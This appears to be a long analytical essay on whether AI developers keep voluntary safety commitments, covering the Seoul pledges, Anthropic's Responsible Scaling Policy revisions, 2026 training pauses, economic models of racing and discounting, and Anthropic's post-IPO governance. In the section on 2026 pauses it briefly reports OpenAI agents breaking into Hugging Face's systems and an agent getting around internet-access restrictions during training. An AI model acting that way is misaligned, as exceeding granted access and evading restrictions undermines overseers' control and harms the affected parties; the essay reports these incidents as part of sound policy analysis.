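At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies went further and agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit the following February. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the strongest clause, in which the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

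Eight of the twenty companies that had signed by November 2025 had not published a framework by then, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included all three Chinese signatories that the paper discusses.

It is harder to say what the published frameworks commit companies to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

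A low score doesn't prove bad faith, since the benchmark draws on earlier work led by one of the study's authors and safety practices in aviation took decades to develop. The wording of the commitments is more telling than the scores. Most companies write that they "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and none scored above 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. If a company has never set a limit, no one can show that it exceeded one. Stelling and colleagues also found that some frameworks had become weaker over time without a clear explanation.

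### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A model that passed the threshold for helping people make biological weapons, for example, would need a stricter set of safeguards, which the company called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause.

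The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research centre GovAI, traces how it changed between versions. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception easier to use. Anthropic could now weaken its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic also pressed the American government to act.

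OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that making it wouldn't meaningfully add to the danger. OpenAI also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

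These clauses make a promise easier to keep, and a company may be more willing to make a promise if it can later withdraw. But they also tie a company's standards to those of its least careful competitor. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to what rivals do, and warn that this could lower standards across the industry.

### Safeguards that the policy produced

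Anthropic fell short of its policy in small ways during the policy's first year. In a 2024 review, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and hadn't designed its tests in one area to provide the safety margin the policy mentioned (Anthropic, 2026). It judged that none of this had created much risk. It then extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six, saying that rushing had made the tests worse.

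The policy faced a more serious test in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest models would help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. Tests hadn't confirmed the risk either, but Anthropic switched on the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

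Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with this work, since the company had to develop better classifiers to comply. This is the best evidence so far that a voluntary promise can change what a developer builds. But the account comes from the company itself, and some rivals have built similar classifiers, though Anthropic thinks its example encouraged them. The account is still plausible, because a safeguard of this kind needs help from many teams with other priorities, and its supporters can cite a published requirement when they ask for that help.

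Anthropic also made the requirement easier to meet that same month by amending a footnote on 14 May 2025. The ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees who try to steal the weights. Previously, the footnote had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state. Anthropic published the change and called it a minor revision, but because it amended the standard just before applying it, it hasn't met the standard it first set.

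### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which removed the commitment to pause. The table shows how the role of competitors changed.

| Version | Main promise | What Anthropic may do if a rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Loosen its limits in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Lower its safeguards if the rival is about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
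| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep existing safeguards and publish goals and risk assessments | Carry on, unless it has a clear lead |

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds were vague. A model could pass most quick tests for biological knowledge and still not be clearly dangerous, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the US government now cared more about growth and competitiveness. Third, no company could meet the highest requirements alone. RAND, a research institute, had concluded in a report that the security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

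A unilateral pause might also do harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make such promises alone "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, CNN).

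In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public but "not hard commitments". It would still delay a model in two situations, both involving AI powerful enough to double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model. The second is when every competitor at that level can show strong safety measures and Anthropic can't yet match them. The new policy doesn't require a delay in the case that worries most people, a close race against at least one careless rival.

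Critics objected that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding, and that many had relied on it when making career decisions. They also questioned the argument about careful and careless developers, because a company that moves as fast as its careless rivals can no longer claim to be careful. They argued that Anthropic had never really committed itself to pausing if it could rewrite the promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

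The timing also raised suspicions. That week, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless Anthropic relaxed its limits on military use. Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the threat and the policy change. Anthropic was also refusing to give way on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, which is some evidence that it wasn't loosening its policies to please the government.

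Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted most of it. They thought Anthropic had three options once a pause looked too damaging. It could pause and fall behind, invoke the exception and argue that its own models added little danger, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company wouldn't follow. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive safeguards.

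Williams and Freund still thought that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others might cite its example to weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return. Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and version 3.0 requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. They also said that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation.

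We can't tell whether Anthropic revised its promise because it learned something or because keeping it seemed too burdensome as the time to do so approached. It did learn that tests were ambiguous and that governments were slow. But it already knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and had written an exception for them. It also made the change before reaching the levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep. A planner who had discounted the burden of a distant pause would have acted the same way. The revision is also hard to reconcile with the promise Anthropic made in Seoul, unless Anthropic considers a risk tolerable whenever its rivals are taking it too.

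Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could pause whenever it thought fit, but did not require it to. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic also announced in April that it had met two of its roadmap goals by launching its ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, so the more detailed targets that replaced it will be a better test.

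### The pauses and delays of 2026

Developers held back several times in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September, an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and some uses of its most capable models until it had better safeguards (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

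KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI also decided in late September to halt the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development, not only at release, for models at its highest risk level, so some of this restraint may have been the framework working as intended.

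These decisions delayed OpenAI and probably reduced its revenue, so they count against the view that a developer will never slow down while its rivals carry on. But OpenAI was responding to harm that had already happened and could bring lawsuits and investigations within months, so even a company with a very high discount rate might have done the same.

In September, Amodei (2026) called on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Amodei writes that no incident prompted the decision, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares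 That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model will last at least six weeks, and the company will extend it if its safeguards aren't good enough in January. Amodei considers this substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. According to Scripps News, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, although it had continued to release updates in recent months.

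The delay also has limits. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei (2026) still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help improve the next generation, but Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. Meanwhile, WPXI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

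Even so, Anthropic accepted a disadvantage that version 3.0 doesn't appear to have required. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, it did something rather like pausing, although it was in a close race, the situation in which it had reserved the right to carry on. This suggests a policy's text is a poor guide to a company's behaviour, since the company may do either more or less than the text requires. It also means the restraint depends on the people now in charge, who could start training again at any time.

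Anthropic has had more trouble keeping another promise from September, which was to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access employees have. It has begun working with such evaluators, and METR reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes this but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which made the same promise, has granted the full access they promised. He attributes this to the expense and the companies' wish to protect trade secrets.

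### Did investors reward the delay?

Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November. They rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. This might suggest that investors are patient and will reward a company for putting safety first.

One day's price can't show this, partly because the essay contained other news. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, which it could now build faster using its model Claude. Mynavi News reports that shares in software companies such as Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day. Investors may have bought Anthropic's shares because they saw evidence that its product could take business from these companies.

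The shares had also been moving sharply for other reasons. Anthropic's valuation reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading, then settled at around $1.3 trillion in less than two weeks.

A six-week delay is also too short to reveal much about investors' discount rates. Suppose it postpones all of Anthropic's future profits by six weeks and changes nothing else. An investor who discounts at 12% a year would value the company 1.3% lower, and one who discounts at 2% would value it 0.2% lower. That difference of about one percentage point would be impossible to detect in a share price this unstable. It matters more to an investor whether the delay lets rivals get ahead or prevents an expensive accident, and she could care about both without looking more than a year or two ahead. To learn about investors' patience, researchers would need many such announcements on days without other news,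 and a comparison with how similar shares moved.

### Broken, revised, kept or exceeded

| Outcome | Cases | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | OpenAI's computing power; publication of a framework by eight Seoul signatories | OpenAI's figures aren't public, and its four years run until July 2027 |
| Revised in the open | Anthropic's promise to pause | Whether Anthropic would ever have paused |
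| Kept, at least in part | Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards; publication by the other twelve Seoul signatories; about half of the White House indicators; access for evaluators | Anthropic narrowed its security standard first, and many of the promises were vague |
| Exceeded | Anthropic's delay of its next model; possibly OpenAI's pauses and shelved release | OpenAI was responding to incidents and may only have been following its framework |

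Companies most fully kept the promises that had a clear test and required moderate resources. Anthropic could build classifiers without stopping work on new models, and a company can publish a framework in a few months. The two promises that failed most visibly would have taken scarce computing power or time away from the main business. But this pattern rests on about ten cases, most of them from two companies, and the best-documented ones come from Anthropic because it publishes more about its policies than its rivals do. A company that quietly dropped an internal safety rule wouldn't appear in the table. The oldest of these promises dates from July 2023, so none has yet had to last four years.

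## Is impatience or competition to blame?

A company would break promises that require giving up computing power or time now if its leaders were impatient, feared losing a race, or had come to think the danger was small. Of these three causes, ordinary impatience explains the least, because much of the harm people fear from AI may be only a few years away, and preventing it looks worthwhile even at high discount rates.

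### How soon is the harm?

Several forecasters shortened their timelines in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance for 2027 at a little under half.

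Other evidence points to slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looks at the tasks that AI companies give their own models. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 to 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than in the fast forecasts. If he is right, superhuman researchers could be many years away.

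Suppose serious harm is two years away on the fast forecast and twenty years away on the slow one. A firm that discounts at 12% a year gives a harm in two years 80% of its full weight and a harm in twenty years 10%. A government that discounts at 2% gives them 96% and 67%. If the firm believes the fast forecast, discounting would lead it to reject a safeguard only when the benefit exceeds the cost by less than about a quarter. If it believes the slow forecast, it would want a benefit nearly ten times the cost.

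A high discount rate could explain weak commitments among people who expect slow progress, but the heads of the leading companies don't seem to expect that. On 30 November, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass humans, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

The risk of extinction might itself make people impatient. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that the resulting extra discounting weakens the incentive to prevent extinction. But a 10% chance of extinction over ten years adds only about one percentage point to the yearly discount rate.

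### What prevention is worth

Governments could justify spending heavily on preventing catastrophes without giving special weight to the far future. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply standard American cost-benefit analysis to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% a decade. An American's chance of dying in such an event within ten years would then be about 1%, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

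Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes vaccine research, monitoring waste water for new germs, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They calculate the benefit in four steps:

1. An event that killed 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people would kill each American with a probability of five in nine. The package therefore lowers each person's risk by about 0.055 percentage points.
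2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves an average of 181,500 lives.
3. The lowest value that the US Department of Transportation places on a life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives at the end of the decade, a discount rate of 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

The benefit is about 1.6 times the cost, even without counting foreigners or smaller disasters. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package passes a cost-benefit test without counting later generations.

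On these cautious assumptions, the package would fail only at a discount rate above about 12%, roughly the average hurdle rate that Poterba and Summers found among large firms. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 points is a better estimate. With that figure and the department's main value of $11.8 million a life, the rate would have to exceed 39% for the package to fail. Present bias doesn't reverse the result either. A planner with a β of 0.7, as in the earlier example, would still value the $646 billion at $452 billion.

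The weakest number is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. Nobody can test that judgement, and if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, the package would not pay for itself on their cautious assumptions. The AI measures have more room for error because they might cost at most $10 billion. By the same arithmetic, they would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000, but this assumes that developers use the research the money funds.

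In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) asks what share of national income a country should spend on reducing this risk. In his model, people divide their income between consumption and safety until a fixed date, when AI may kill everyone. His baseline assumes that the date is ten years away and the risk is 1%. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. Jones values a life at $10 million, discounts at about 1% a year and gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. For comparison, he notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

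The timing of the danger affects the best level of spending less than one might expect. It is 16.9% of GDP a year if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty years away. Jones explains that more years of investment can make up for less in each year. Total spending rises from about 85% of one year's GDP to about 200%.

Jones uses a low discount rate, but a higher one doesn't overturn his result. Raising the rate to 7% in his baseline, with the value of life unchanged, lowers optimal spending from 15.8% of GDP to about 10%, and raising it to 12% lowers optimal spending to about 5%. One per cent of American GDP is about $280 billion. Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, based partly on an estimate for 2020. Spending has surely grown since then, but impatience alone can't explain such a large gap.

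Jones had to guess how well money reduces the risk, since there is no record to learn from. When he ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33% of them. He told Gilson (2026), who wrote about the work for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number was.

He also assumes that AI will be developed, so he doesn't ask whether its benefits justify the danger. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma*, he found that people might accept fairly large risks if AI would also help them live longer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* finds the case for accepting such risks weaker if society can pause deployment to work on safety, or if the economy can grow without advanced AI. Still, a person may want faster progress for the sake of new medicines rather than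 out of impatience.

A measure that passes these tests for society may still cost a single company, or even a single country, more than it would gain. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The United States would gain $646 billion, less than the cost of funding the measure alone, but a group of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it paid.

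### A race as a repeated game

Suppose two developers decide each quarter whether to keep a shared safety rule, and their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If both keep the rule, each gets 3. If both break it, each gets 1. If only one breaks it, that developer gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each does better by breaking the rule whatever the other does, so both break it and get 1.

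Playing repeatedly gives the developers a reason to cooperate. Suppose each keeps the rule until the other breaks it, and then breaks it in every later round. If d is the discount factor for one round, keeping the rule for ever is worth 3/(1 − d). Breaking it is worth 5 now and 1 in each later round, or 5 + d/(1 − d). Keeping the rule is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, or d ≥ 0.5.

A developer that discounts at 15% a year has a quarterly discount factor of about 0.97, far above the minimum needed for cooperation. Impatience alone would make it break the rule only if its annual discount rate exceeded 1,500%.

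The race may also end, leaving no later rounds in which the developer's rival can retaliate. If each round has a probability q of being the last, the effective discount factor is 0.97 × (1 − q), which falls below 0.5 when q is more than about 48%. Even the fast forecasts imply a lower q. If superhuman AI researchers would settle the race and have a 60% chance of arriving within a year, the chance of the race ending is about 20% a quarter, and cooperation can still hold.

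Cooperation becomes much more fragile if breaking the rule could win a large prize. If the developer that breaks it alone gets 50 instead of 5, d has to be at least 0.96 for cooperation to hold. Even a 1% chance each quarter that the race will end is then enough to make breaking the rule worthwhile.

The example also assumes that each developer immediately sees what the other has done. If cheating takes k rounds to discover, the cheating developer collects 5 in each round, and cooperation requires d^k ≥ 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.97 and no expected end to the race, cooperation could survive a delay of nearly five years. If the race has a 20% chance of ending each quarter, cheating becomes the better choice once it can stay hidden for nine months. False alarms will also make cooperation collapse, because a developer that wrongly thinks its rival has cheated will retaliate.

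The model leaves out other complications. A real race has more than two developers, of unequal strength. If everyone knew which round would be the last, they would all break the rule in that round, so nobody would have a reason to keep it in the round before, and so on back to the start. Even when cooperation can hold, two developers that each expect the other to cheat will both cheat. The payoffs also leave out harm to the public.

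AI developers are hard to monitor in practice because their strongest models are often unreleased. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR needed access inside Anthropic to estimate how fast the company was progressing, and that Anthropic redacted some of the key findings from the published report. Amodei's proposals for federal law would make cheating harder to hide. Companies would have to assess risks before each training run, before using a model internally and before releasing it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

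### What the companies ask for

AI companies have mostly asked for rules that cover everyone, as a company would if it feared its rivals, whereas one that worried only about its own present bias would want a rule to restrain itself whatever its rivals did. Anthropic cited competition when it dropped its promise to pause, and Amodei now argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", as Axios reports. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

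These requests may not be entirely sincere. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies could afford to comply with the rules and start-ups couldn't. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a single company can exercise some restraint despite competition.

Antitrust law may prevent competitors from cooperating even when they want to. On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over an alleged agreement to slow down. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own but object to a joint slowdown. The complaint quotes the companies' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan,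 2026) reports that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it gives companies a reason to avoid explicit agreements. They could still slow down alone, but that would put them at a greater disadvantage than slowing down together.

### Voluntary pledges with penalties

Rivals might keep an agreement more reliably if breaking it carried a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a model of a race between two developers. Safe work costs more and takes longer than unsafe work, but unsafe work may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. The first to finish wins a large prize, which the two share if they finish together. Han and colleagues calculate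 which strategies spread in a population of 100 developers that meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever does best.

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and there are no pledges or penalties, the outcome depends on the risk of disaster:

| Risk of disaster | What spreads | What is best for the developers as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Unsafe work | Safe work |
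| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

A penalty for unsafe work is useful only when the risk is between 33% and 78%. In that range, developers choose unsafe work although they would all do better if everyone worked safely. Punishing all unsafe work can help there, but it also holds back fast work when the risk is low. Regulators may not know the risk in advance, so they can't easily limit the penalty to the range where it is useful.

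Han and colleagues instead let developers sign a mutual pledge to work safely, which takes effect only if both sign. A developer that signs and then works unsafely is slowed down as punishment, but one that refuses to sign is not. Over much of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to sign, work safely with anyone else who signs, and punish those who break the pledge. Developers using this strategy work unsafely when a rival refuses to sign, so the rival gains no lead by refusing. When the risk is low, most developers refuse the pledge and work fast. The results are similar when an outside institution imposes the penalty.

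The penalty has to hurt the cheater much more than the developer who imposes it. When punishing a rival slowed both developers equally, some developers signed the pledge and cheated. The model also assumes that a developer can tell when its rival has broken the pledge. The White House accord and the Seoul commitments have no comparable penalty, so under this model there is little reason to expect companies to keep them.

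A more serious limitation is that a disaster in the model harms only the developer that caused it. If disasters also harmed the public, unsafe work could become the worse choice for society at risks far below 33%. As it stands, a 10% chance of a catastrophe counts as low in the model, and developers are free to take it.

### Disagreement about the danger

A patient person with no competitors may still refuse to pay for a safeguard because she thinks the danger is tiny. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley warn that researchers' answers to an earlier survey varied implausibly with small changes in wording.

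In Jones's model, spending on safety is worthwhile only if ξ × T × W is greater than 1. Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and W is the value of the lives at stake from the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. The baseline gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product is 0.3, and optimal spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to zero. Raising the discount rate from 1% to 12% lowers optimal spending only to about 5%. People who disagree about the size of the risk can therefore differ more over safety spending than people who disagree about how much the future matters.

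A group of developers is also likely to act on the lowest estimate of the danger, because the developer with that estimate is the most likely to go ahead. Shulman and Thornley call this a winner's curse. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous system is safe and releasing it. The chance that at least one releases it is 67%. This can happen even if all five are patient and none cares about winning.

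People inside the same company also disagree. Axios reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. These employees and their leaders face the same competitors and have much of the same information, so neither impatience nor rivalry fully explains why the leaders have kept training new models.

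### Matching remedies to causes

A change of leadership can also end a promise, but the risk depends on how soon the danger arrives. The chief executive in the earlier examples, with her 20% chance of leaving each year, has a 64% chance of still being in the job after two years and an 11% chance after ten. If the danger is close, the people making promises now will probably have to keep them.

Several causes can operate at once. A law that covers every developer would reduce competitive pressure, but it wouldn't establish how dangerous a model is. The law may also backfire if its penalties are too weak.

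| Cause | What would point to it | Remedy that fits | What would do little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatience | A company drops a safeguard when the bill arrives, although its rivals keep theirs | A cost that falls due at once, such as a penalty or a yearly insurance premium | A promise to act later |
| Rivalry | Companies say they will slow down if others do | The same rule for all leading developers, with inspections and penalties | A pledge by one company |
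| Doubt about the risk | People with the same rivals and deadlines disagree about the danger | Independent testing, and safeguards that depend on the results | Longer terms for leaders |
| Turnover of leaders | A promise lapses after a change of chief executive or government | A charter or law that a successor can't change alone | A personal assurance from the current leader |

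## Can a company bind itself to safety?

A company can write its founding documents so that investors can't easily make it abandon safety, but it is harder to write them so that its own leaders must choose safety when they would rather not. When Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, it had strong protection against investors and weaker protection against its founders. The seven founders control most of the shareholder vote, while a trust with no financial stake elects four of the seven directors, though it needs consent to elect one of those four.

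Companies use four main devices to protect a mission. To judge a device, it helps to know who can change it, who can enforce it, and whether it still works when safety is expensive. The table covers the first two in general terms.

| Device | What it does | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors must balance profit against a public purpose | The board and a majority of shareholder votes | Shareholders |
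| Special voting share | A small group can outvote the other investors | Usually nobody without the holder's consent | The holder, by voting |
| Trust that appoints directors | People with no financial stake choose some or all of the board | Whoever the charter and the trust agreement name | The trustees, by replacing directors |
| Foundation as owner | A non-profit holds control and has no owners who could sell it | The foundation's board, often with a public authority's consent | The foundation and the authority that supervises it |

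### What a public benefit corporation must do

Directors of an ordinary American company can spend money on safety if they can argue that shareholders will eventually gain. They have less freedom when someone offers to buy the company. In an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed other interests.

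A public benefit corporation writes a public purpose into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors must balance this purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects.

The duty to "balance" gives directors wide discretion. Under Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. Suppose a new model passes nine safety tests and fails the tenth. One board delays it for six months, and another releases it because it will speed up medical research. Both boards could probably defend their decisions in court.

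Only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. In a listed company, they must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 for 20 November, at which $2 million buys about 22,500 shares. A pension fund could easily hold that many, but a person harmed by an AI system can't sue under this duty unless she also meets the threshold. Most shareholders have more to gain from profit than from caution.

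A company can also give up its status by amending its charter. Delaware used to require two-thirds of the votes for this, but since 2020 it has required only a majority, unless the charter requires more. The board has to approve the amendment first, so the power to choose directors matters here too.

There is little evidence on how durable public benefit corporation status is in listed companies. Boston 25 News notes that the few listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are all much smaller than Anthropic. The software company Veeva listed as an ordinary company in 2013 and became a public benefit corporation in 2021, so public shareholders will sometimes accept the change.

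Etsy, an online marketplace for crafts, went public in 2015 with a certificate for its social and environmental standards from the non-profit B Lab. To keep the certificate, it would have had to become a public benefit corporation. In 2017, activist investors pressed for higher profits, the board replaced the chief executive, and Etsy let the certificate lapse. Etsy never became a public benefit corporation, so its case can't show whether that legal status would have survived the pressure. It suggests, though, that a company should adopt any protection before investors start to object.

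### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of share, which separate votes from profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote, between them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
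| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners and a charitable fund | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The founders would still outvote a bidder who bought every Class A share. New shares can't dilute their majority, because the Class F share's voting weight adjusts to stay at 50.1%. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that this makes an unwanted merger or the removal of directors harder. Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock, but Zinner points out that these shares carry no general vote.

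Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share and that a majority usually decides. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the public's. The share keeps its full voting weight even if founders leave, as long as at least three remain. With only three left, two people could decide most shareholder votes. If the number stays below three for 90 days, a further 450-day period begins, after which the company buys the share back for nothing.

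Founders of technology companies often keep control in this way. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies can probably demand the most control, so the structure may not have caused the difference. A high share price also isn't evidence that a company treats outsiders well.

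The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock. This reduces but doesn't remove their financial interest in taking risks. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $21 billion at $88.91 a share. After giving away 80%, a founder would still hold about $4.3 billion. A safety measure that cut the share price by a tenth would cost her $430 million and her chosen causes $1.7 billion.

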